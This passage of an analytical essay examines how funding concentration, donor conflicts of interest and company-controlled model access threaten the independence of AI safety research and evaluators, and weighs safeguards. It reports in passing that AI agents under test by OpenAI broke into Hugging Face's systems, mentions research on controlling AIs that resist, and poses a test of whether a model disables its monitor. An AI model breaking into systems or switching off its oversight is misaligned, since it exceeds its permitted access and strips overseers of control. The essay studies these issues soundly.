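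WHO's experience shows that advance notice gives little protection if funding stops during the notice period. The United States gave the required year's notice before leaving but stopped funding WHO during that year, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that WHO maintains the country also had to pay its debts before leaving, which an administration official denied. The notice gave WHO time to plan its cuts, but no income to soften them. WHO's members later suspended US voting rights for the 2027 assembly, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, though this has little effect on a country that has already left.

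A useful exit clause would therefore commit the funder to a final payment, such as one year's budget, whatever its reason for leaving.

### Caps on one funder's share

US tax law weakly limits how much a public charity can depend on one donor. To qualify as public charities, many nonprofits must normally get at least a third of their support from governments and the general public, and one private donor's gifts count toward that third only up to 2% of the organization's total support. A nonprofit that fails the test may become a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. One donor can still provide about two-thirds of a public charity's budget and have a lot of leverage over it. The rule exists to classify charities for tax purposes, and there seems to be no research on whether it makes them more willing to displease their donors.

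A stricter cap could do a lot of damage. For example, if an organization that gets $9 million from one funder and $3 million from others adopted a 25% cap and found no new donors, it could accept only $1 million from the large funder. Its budget would fall from $12 million to $4 million. Even a 50% cap would halve the budget. A cap is more realistic as a target that an organization approaches over several years, with the main funder paying for the fundraising. A cap also helps less when the other funders share the main funder's views.

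### What funders lose

All of these arrangements make it harder to stop paying for bad research. Suppose a foundation supports 100 laboratories at $1 million a year each, and 15 of them stop doing useful work after the first year. The foundation spends another $30 million on those 15 if its grants last three years, and $90 million if they last seven. That money could have supported better scientists.

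Michael Lauer, then in charge of NIH's grants to outside researchers, argued in *In Research, Time is as Important as Money* that NIH would be a poor steward of taxpayers' money if it funded "unproductive investigators for long periods." One of NIH's institutes offers eight-year awards but can end them after a review in the fifth year. In *Designing Scientific Grants*, a review of the economics of grants, Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) also favor paying in stages.

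But a funder still has leverage over researchers if it can end their support. The theory that Azoulay and colleagues tested implies that a funder best encourages exploration by promising not to end support after poor early results, even if stopping would by then make sense. HHMI compromised by delaying its strict review. It dropped about 15% of investigators after their first term, when recent publications made little difference to the decision, and 28% of the rest after their second, when publications mattered a lot.

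Outsiders often can't tell whether a funder has dropped a team for weak work or for an unwelcome finding, and the funder may not be sure itself. HHMI has leading scientists from outside the institute review its investigators. A foundation with a strategy to defend could do the same and publish the panel's advice. It could still end weak projects, but it would have to explain dropping a team the panel had praised.

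## How dependent are AI safety organizations on their funders?

An outside panel can judge whether a foundation had good reasons to stop funding a team only if the field has enough experts who don't depend on that foundation. Such a panel is hard to assemble in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Governments and AI companies do some of this work. Much of the rest happens at nonprofits that rely on donations, and most of that money has come from one married couple.

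### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, directs grants mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A compilation of public figures from mid-2026 put it far ahead of other donors to AI safety:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its staff's forecast |
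| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Its first-half total, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A guess from its grants so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of its planned range |

With the smaller funders included, Coefficient gave nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total and would give a little over half in 2026.

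All these figures are rough. The $400 million leaves out any grants that Coefficient did not publish, and Macroscopic's $100 million may include its other causes, such as animal welfare. The compilation also counts some money twice, because Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes its own grants.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, a Coefficient staff member forecast $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures. That is hard to reconcile with Coefficient's other plans. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient expects to give about $2 billion to all causes this year, roughly half of it as a special allocation to global health charities. If the forecast and TNW's figures were both right, almost nothing would remain for Coefficient's other programs.

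Coefficient's share is also uncertain because people define the field differently. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety that year, while the compilation's total for 2025 is only about $550 million, even after a year of fast growth.

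*2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025. But outside donors had mostly supported global health, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). Coefficient's AI grantees therefore still depend mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff, and Tuna chairs Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

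### What Coefficient's money does

Coefficient often decides what work should exist before anyone applies to do it. Its recruitment post describes how grantmakers identify a gap in the field, find a founder and help them start an organization to fill it. The grantmakers had dozens of such projects in mind. This is a sensible way to get neglected work done, but the funder chooses the new organization's mission and may be its only donor.

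One funder's mistakes also affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admitted it had been slow to see how advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund had already supported some of that work. It called its share of the field's funding "concentrated" and asked other donors to correct its "blind spots."

Many of Coefficient's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. The recruitment post gives this as one reason why good organizations can be short of money while Coefficient has plenty, since donations from others are scarcer.

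Relying on a foundation can, however, make an organization less dependent on AI companies. In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to resist. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to analyze the incident. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. With a grant that size, Redwood has little need to worry about whether OpenAI will hire it again.

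Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support." He has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right about Redwood.

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has the clearest tie of any donor to an AI company. It owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion by one 2026 estimate. It planned to give at least $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. If a safety finding lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation's stake would lose about $2.2 billion, more than twice that minimum. The foundation therefore has a financial interest in what safety research finds, though it might fund the research anyway because preventing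 harm is part of its purpose.

Several other donors invested in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Anthropic announced that year that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first major funding round, and that the other investors included Moskovitz, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt's science foundation funds AI safety research, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research is now Macroscopic. An organization could receive grants from all four and believe it had diversified its funding, although all four had invested in Anthropic.

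Tallinn has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-compiled page and therefore weak evidence, reports that Moskovitz moved $500 million of his Anthropic investment into a nonprofit vehicle. Both arrangements reduce the donor's personal gain, but a conflict of interest remains because the donor still has more to give away if the company does well.

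The personal ties between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic's leaders are older than Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was a small nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The public grant page disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei. Amodei now runs Anthropic. His sister Daniela, its president, is married to Karnofsky, who has also joined the company, as Fortune (2025) reported. Karnofsky has disclosed that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI.

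Anthropic's staff may soon become major donors. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, or about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The pledges are not legally enforceable. Some of the money would probably go to nonprofits that evaluate Anthropic's models, because many Anthropic employees share social circles with the evaluators. Transformer's reporting on this money also depends partly on Coefficient, which the article discloses is Transformer's main funder.

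Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Under Coefficient's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, staff who investigate grants must list close friends, partners, relatives, former employers and financial interests that overlap with their work, and update the list at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers can then remove staff from a decision, bring in an independent reviewer, or have staff disclose the conflict to the people who approve the grant. The policy discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and bans them from trading shares on a restricted list.

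These are reasonable rules for staff, but the public summary sets none for the donors. Coefficient partly addressed this in October 2026, when it said it would donate any equity it received from investments in AI and biosecurity companies to a charity that distributes malaria nets. The aim is to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent," according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies it funds this way. The commitment applies to future equity, so it would not by itself cover the Anthropic shares Moskovitz bought in 2021.

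Donors' holdings also affect how secure their grants are. TNW argues that if AI companies lose value, the budget for scrutinizing them will shrink too. Having several donors then gives less protection than it seems to, because one market fall could hit them all. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, raises the same worry about Tallinn and Moskovitz. One person Chen consulted thought the loss of funding might matter less, because safety work would also be less urgent if AI development stalled. That seems right if the technology disappoints, but not if investors paid too much for companies whose systems keep improving.

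### Money that disappeared

The AI safety field abruptly lost a major donor in 2022. In February of that year, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, was at its peak, his foundation launched the Future Fund to support work on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. By September, the fund had committed about $160 million. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned, saying they would probably be unable to honor many of the grants they had promised. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing customers' money.

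The managers of FTX's bankruptcy argued that its grants had come from money owed to the exchange's customers, and sought some of them back. Effective Ventures, a British and American charity group, agreed to return nearly $27 million. Grantees therefore had to worry about money they had already received as well as money they were expecting. FTX had also invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic, and the bankruptcy managers sold shares for $884 million to help repay customers.

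There is no sign that the Future Fund's collapse changed anyone's findings, or that the fund had tried to influence them. Grantees lost income, and the field's funding became more concentrated because many of them turned to Open Philanthropy for help. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a 2026 essay, calls a dominant funder "a single point of failure" and cites FTX as a warning. The collapse of Good Ventures would now do more damage than the Future Fund's did, because Good Ventures supplies a much larger share of the field's budget.

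In 2024, Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it would stop funding several areas. These reportedly included wild animal welfare, research on whether AI systems could have experiences, and the rationalist community, an online movement in which many AI safety researchers started out. Moskovitz said that controversial grants took up his and Tuna's attention and energy as well as their money, and hurt their reputations. Oliver Habryka, whose organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said that the decision had cut Lightcone off from Open Philanthropy's funding, and he appealed to the public for donations.

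Nobody has shown that Good Ventures left over a research finding. But other grantees could infer from Moskovitz's explanation that embarrassing him could lose them funding. The head of an AI policy group who is considering a harsh article about a company or a politician can't know whether Good Ventures would see it as useful criticism or as further harm to its reputation, so she has a reason to tone it down. Coefficient Giving has since confirmed that some promising work remains outside Good Ventures' scope, such as that of certain conservative groups working on AI policy.

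In some areas the damage was temporary. Longview now runs a fund for research on digital minds, and Moskovitz is among the initial backers of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking program that Habryka announced in 2026.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath concerned a funder's secrecy. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, released this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. Mathematicians had written the problems for Epoch, which kept most of them private so that AI models could not learn the answers. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch updated its paper around the same time to disclose that OpenAI had supported the project.

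OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians had not known this, and some said they might not have contributed if they had. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder until around o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for transparency. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding some as a check.

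Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI broke that promise, and Epoch's lead mathematician said at the time that he believed the score was genuine. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version on a different set of problems in December, and had probably let it use more computing power. The lower score is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but Epoch's decision to publish it is good evidence that Epoch was willing to report an inconvenient result about a company that had paid it.

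The secrecy clause, like the one in Willie Soon's contracts, caused harm without any interference in the results. For the first weeks after FrontierMath's release, readers judged the benchmark without knowing that a company whose models it would rank had paid for it and could see most of the answers.

### Company money in computing research

Nobody seems to have studied whether the findings of AI safety studies differ depending on who funded them. The closest evidence is about company funding in computing more broadly.

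*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, using their acknowledgments to identify funders. Companies had funded 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that the share may have fallen after 2020 because companies were publishing more of their work on their own websites.

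Company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no acknowledged funding. Some of the other comparisons are weaker than they look:

- *Highly cited papers.* Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding. They appear to have got these shares by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. This index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so a small group gets a higher share even if its papers are no better cited.
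- *Strength of the link.* The correlation between funding type and citations was 0.133. That would explain about 2% of the variation in citations, not 13.3% as the paper states.
- *Insularity.* Company-funded papers cited each other slightly more than other papers cited them. But the other two groups favored their own kind even more.

The study is good evidence that company-funded work gets a lot of attention, but not that the funding causes it. It did not examine whether the papers' conclusions suited their funders.

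Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched public records for company ties in 295 research articles about social media. They counted funding, joint papers or employment that linked an author to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the three to five years that the journal's disclosure policy covered. They found ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% revealed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

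Of the 80 academic editors who handled the articles, 34% also had at least one industry tie, and editors with a recent tie handled about a third of the papers the group oversaw. None of the published articles disclosed the editors' ties. Counting authors, editors and reviewers together, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the articles had some link to industry. This estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named. The most common tie was a joint paper with a company's employee, which is a much weaker reason for bias than a salary. But public records revealed only 14% of the years in which editors' CVs showed company funding, so the search probably missed many authors' grants.

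Companies can also gain leverage by controlling what researchers need. In their 2025 article on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that social media companies own the data outsiders need to study the harms of their platforms. Similarly, AI safety researchers often need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. A company can also support researchers with free use of its own product. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's tool for training models. Such credits are useful to a small team, but they favor projects the tool can support, and a team that builds its methods around the tool may need more credits from the same company.

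### Alarm and reassurance

Funding can bias AI safety research toward finding either more danger or less, whereas tobacco companies wanted research that made cigarettes look less dangerous. For example, a team might test whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. If it finds no danger, the model's developer can cite the result in its favor. But a foundation that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on catastrophic risk may find the result awkward, and the team may worry that the foundation will move its money elsewhere. If the team finds that the model is dangerous, the result creates a problem for the developer and strengthens the foundation's case for its work.

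Critics have accused safety donors of both biases. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests." Neither is neutral, since Sacks wanted lighter regulation and Elmore wanted a grant. Both complaints could be true, because a donor could fund warnings about AI in general and still avoid groups that want to stop the company its friends run.

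A funder's interests can therefore be hard to determine. Anthropic itself warns that AI could be catastrophic, so an alarming finding about AI in general may make it look responsible. A finding that Anthropic's own safeguards had failed would support the concerns of a donor who worries about AI, but would reduce the value of that donor's Anthropic shares. A grantee who wanted to please the donor might not know which result to hope for. Such a donor is a poor substitute for two funders with opposing interests, because outsiders can't tell which interest will influence the donor more.

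Some evidence counts against the idea that funding simply biases AI safety research toward alarm. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest to challenge its own views on AI risk and gave $225,000 in prizes. Most of the winners argued that some danger was less likely or further off than people in the field believed. In 2025, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they had expected to be faster. That result undercut predictions of very rapid AI progress, which many of the field's donors took seriously.

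Neither example was very threatening, however. The prize money was tiny compared with the grants, and a trial that finds early-2025 tools disappointing doesn't settle what later ones can do. The bigger influence is probably selection. A funder that believes AI could cause a catastrophe will mostly support people who agree, and they will mostly study how one could happen. A researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated has less reason to enter the field and would have trouble raising $36 million to make that case.

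## Which safeguards could protect AI safety research?

Nobody has tested whether any safeguard makes AI safety researchers more willing to publish inconvenient results. The case for each safeguard is inferred from pollution audits, drug trials and other fields, and it fits some organizations better than others. A group that tests companies' models can't work unless the companies give it access. An academic lab has a university's support but may need a company's computing power. A policy institute can often work without model access or a company's computing power, but it needs donors who will tolerate its opinions.

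### Should evaluators take company money?

The nonprofit evaluator METR is funded mainly by donations. It reports that it has never accepted funding from an AI company, and it refuses gifts from people who work at frontier companies, meaning those with the most capable models. Refusing those gifts will matter more if Anthropic's founders and staff give away the billions they have promised. Gifts through the donation site every.org reach METR in unrestricted batches, according to METR's *Why donate?*, so a small donor can't easily attach a condition.

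METR's published rule names employees but not investors. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donors both invested in Anthropic. METR's donor list also gives no amounts, so outsiders can't calculate how much it depends on the largest. Epoch AI's *Our funding* is more open, listing each gift of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

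Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the result and separate grants or investments from organizations Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but a company that dislikes a report can still hire a different evaluator next time, as factories in Gujarat could under the old audit system.

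Other professions try to limit how much an auditor earns from any one client. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite a typical benchmark of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They doubt that AI auditors could meet it, because there are so few frontier companies. An auditor whose income came only from these companies, in equal shares, would need seven of them as clients to get below 15%.

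Relying on donations avoids that problem, but a charity that must match AI companies' salaries needs large donors. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with these companies for staff, because judging their safety arguments requires people who could work there.

### Access to models

An evaluator can refuse a company's money and still depend on its goodwill. METR openly acknowledged this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and gave it confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI.

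None of the companies could veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier agreements. But each could redact its own confidential information and could leave unannounced any time before it approved the release of that information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

METR wrote that it had offered this silent exit because its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it had been slow to contest redactions for the same reason. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out a shaky claim is often good practice, and METR stands by its conclusions, but it adjusted its work to stay on good terms with companies even though it takes no money from them. This incentive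 is much like renewal risk, with access to the next model at stake instead of the next grant.

Companies also give METR many free tokens, the units of text that AI companies normally charge for processing. A company can withdraw these credits far more easily than a foundation can take back a grant. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but credits as only partly the evaluator's own. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects they examined, researchers who designed the tests but didn't control the infrastructure had at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to keep testing as part of independence. They also set aside the risk that a donor won't renew a grant.

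Confidentiality is another difficulty. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, covering funding and relationships with companies as well as unreleased models. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing. Companies have good reasons to want this secrecy, but colleagues who don't know about a test can't object if its results never appear.

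Career ties can also weaken independence, because a researcher may not want to embarrass a likely future employer. Holden Karnofsky went from running the field's largest funder to working at Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its grant investigators are "often closely tied" to other funders and grantees. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors in either direction. Because experts are scarce, they would let recent company employees work on an audit as specialists, but not lead it.

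In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that tensions over publishing the findings have already arisen. Embedded evaluators will see more than outsiders do, but they will also work daily alongside the people they evaluate.

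### Standards and laws

Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the launch of a network of evaluation organizations with the same name. The network has issued a standard, AEF-1, under which payment can't depend on the result and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Under the standard, evaluators should also have enough access, time and computing power, and should control their methods and how they present their findings.

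AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet the standard and lose access soon afterward. It also deals mainly with the companies under test, and much less with evaluators that get most of their budget from one foundation. The standard is too new for anyone to know whether it changes what evaluators publish.

Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law of July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual audits from 2028, by auditors who are financially independent of frontier companies. A California law creates an official status for qualified evaluators but doesn't require any company to use one. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to advise on independence requirements for outside evaluators under the EU's AI Act. A company that must undergo audits can't shut out every evaluator, but if it can choose its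 auditor, it can still replace a strict one.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies be required to pay fees into a common fund, and that a separate administrator, rather than the companies, select, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. Evaluators could formally report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding data. The design resembles the Gujarat experiment, but nobody has tried it in AI.

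The closest existing arrangement is much smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. It has a little over $10 million for grants to independent researchers. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, an outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, an industry group that the four companies founded, has managed the fund since then.

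There is no sign that this change has biased the grants. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the Forum chose the latest grants from more than 100 proposals. But the fund lost the separation that an outside administrator had provided, because nobody had arranged a successor. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the Forum also start a larger pool to pay for evaluations. That might raise money quickly, but companies could stop paying into a voluntary pool after a bad report.

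### Academic labs and policy institutes

University researchers already have some of the protections that evaluators lack. Their contract offices can refuse to give a funder a veto, and some journals will accept a study before anyone has run the tests. Researchers can also study models whose weights are public, on machines that no AI company controls, although the results may not apply to companies' newest internal systems.

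Computing power is harder to secure. *Funders*, the donor page of a Stanford Graduate School of Business research lab that doesn't specialize in AI safety, lists Amazon cloud credits that come through a university institute. The lab accepts only donations that preserve its independence. Routing credits through a university gives researchers some distance from the company, provided the university decides who gets them. The credits should also last as long as the project, or a doctoral student could lose them halfway through a thesis.

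Registration offers a policy institute little protection because the institute mostly publishes arguments instead of test results. It would gain more from unrestricted money, a public list of each donor's share, and reviewers who disagree with its usual position. The AI Now Institute has refused corporate donations since 2022, according to Longterm Wiki. Such a ban limits companies' leverage but can make an institute more dependent on foundations.

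A financial reserve helps protect an institute's independence from any donor, because it gives the institute time to replace a donor it has offended. Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay that draws on Redwood's tax filing. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its remaining $6.5 million would have covered about two more years at that rate. The fall in revenue may look worse than it was, since nonprofits often record a multiyear grant as income all at once.

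### Two large funders or one twice the size?

Creating a second funder as large as AI safety's largest would add as much money as doubling the largest funder's budget, and would also make the field less dependent on a single funder. An organization that one funder turned down could apply to the other, and a scandal or market crash that hit one funder wouldn't threaten the whole field. Grantees would also have less reason to build their plans around one program officer's tastes.

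Having more than one possible funder protects an unwelcome project more when the funders decide independently. Suppose each would reject a good proposal half the time because it challenges the funder's beliefs. With one funder, the applicant has a 50% chance of getting nothing. With two that decide independently, the chance falls to 25%. If the two rely on the same advisers in 60% of cases and always agree in those cases, but decide independently in the rest, the chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25%, or 40%.

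The funding of FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety lab, shows how hard it is to count separate funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters: the AI Safety Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. FAR.AI says this variety protects its independence. But Schmidt Sciences also contributes to the AI Safety Fund, as does Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and CSET began in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The announcement doesn't break down the $30 million, so one supporter may have given most of it.

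Shared beliefs can limit research independence as much as shared funding can. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and company staff move in the same circles and think alike about AI risk, which could create a "monoculture." A second funder that hired from those circles would probably reject many of the same proposals as the first.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to get separate opinions within one funder. Several recommenders each estimate how much good each additional amount of money would do if given to each applicant. Software then simulates how each recommender would spend a share of the budget, and the donors decide the final amounts. If six recommenders controlled $1 million each and only one liked a proposal, it could still get up to $1 million, whereas a majority vote would give it nothing. This should help unpopular ideas, but Tallinn remains the main donor,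 and the process doesn't help applicants he decides not to fund.

There is also a good case for one expert funder. Few people have experience judging AI safety grants, and a new foundation would probably hire them away from the old one. A single funder can see the whole field and avoid paying twice for the same work. It may make fewer dangerous mistakes. If each funder has a 5% chance of backing a harmful project, such as one that publishes a method for making AI systems more dangerous, the chance that at least one of two independent funders will do so is almost 10%.

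Expertise doesn't protect a team whose finding contradicts the expert's view, though. A second large funder would help protect research independence if its reviewers came from outside the first one's circle, and it would be worth having even if some of its early grants were worse. A second funder with the same advisers would add paperwork but little independence.

### An evaluator with one main donor

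In a hypothetical case, an evaluator spends $5 million a year, and $3 million (60%) of it comes from a foundation that worries about catastrophic risk. A company lets the evaluator test its models before release. The evaluator wants to know whether a new model will switch off the software that monitors it.

If an evaluator finds that a company's model behaves badly, the company may be annoyed. Suppose this cuts the evaluator's chance of access to the next model by 20 percentage points, and that losing access would cost it $1.5 million in grants from donors who pay it to test unreleased models. The expected loss is 0.2 × $1.5 million, or $0.3 million. If the model behaves well, the foundation may decide that the work is less urgent. A 10-point fall in the chance of renewing a $3 million grant would also mean an expected loss of $0.3 million (0.1 × $3 million). Unless the side that likes the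 result rewards the evaluator, it can expect to lose money by giving a clear answer either way, so a vague report is the safest.

Four safeguards would each help with part of this:

| Safeguard | What it would reduce | What would remain | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The foundation's leverage over $3 million | The company can refuse access | Pollution audits and the Health Effects Institute |
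| Publication clause | The company's power to veto or delay the report | The company can withhold its next model | Disputes over drug trials |
| Advance registration of tests | Dropping a planned test or moving the pass mark | The choice of which tests to plan | Heart trials and psychology |
| Notice of exit | Sudden closure and silent withdrawal | The evaluator still loses the money or access later | Scientists' grants and WHO's budget |

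A pooled fund would help most with the reassuring result. If the foundation supplied a third of the fund and then left, and the fund passed the whole loss on to the evaluator, the evaluator would lose $1 million instead of $3 million. Its expected loss would fall from $0.3 million to $0.1 million. The loss from the alarming result would stay the same unless the fund's administrator could also require the company to give access.

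An evaluator would register its tests by depositing its plan and pass mark with an outside body before starting. The plan would have to stay secret until the tests were over, so that the company couldn't train the model to pass them. Testers also find behavior that nobody planned to look for. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators report such findings separately from the planned tests, but registration can't reveal whether an evaluator has left any out.

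Requiring the foundation to give notice before it leaves would work only if it also had to pay a final year's $3 million, since notice alone did little for WHO. The company would have to announce that it was ending access and let the evaluator finish its current tests. This would prevent the kind of unannounced exit that METR's pilot allowed.

Even with all four safeguards, the company could invite a friendlier evaluator next time. An administrator who assigned evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat, could prevent that. The foundation could also move its money to a group that shares its fears, and a contract with the first evaluator would not prevent that move.
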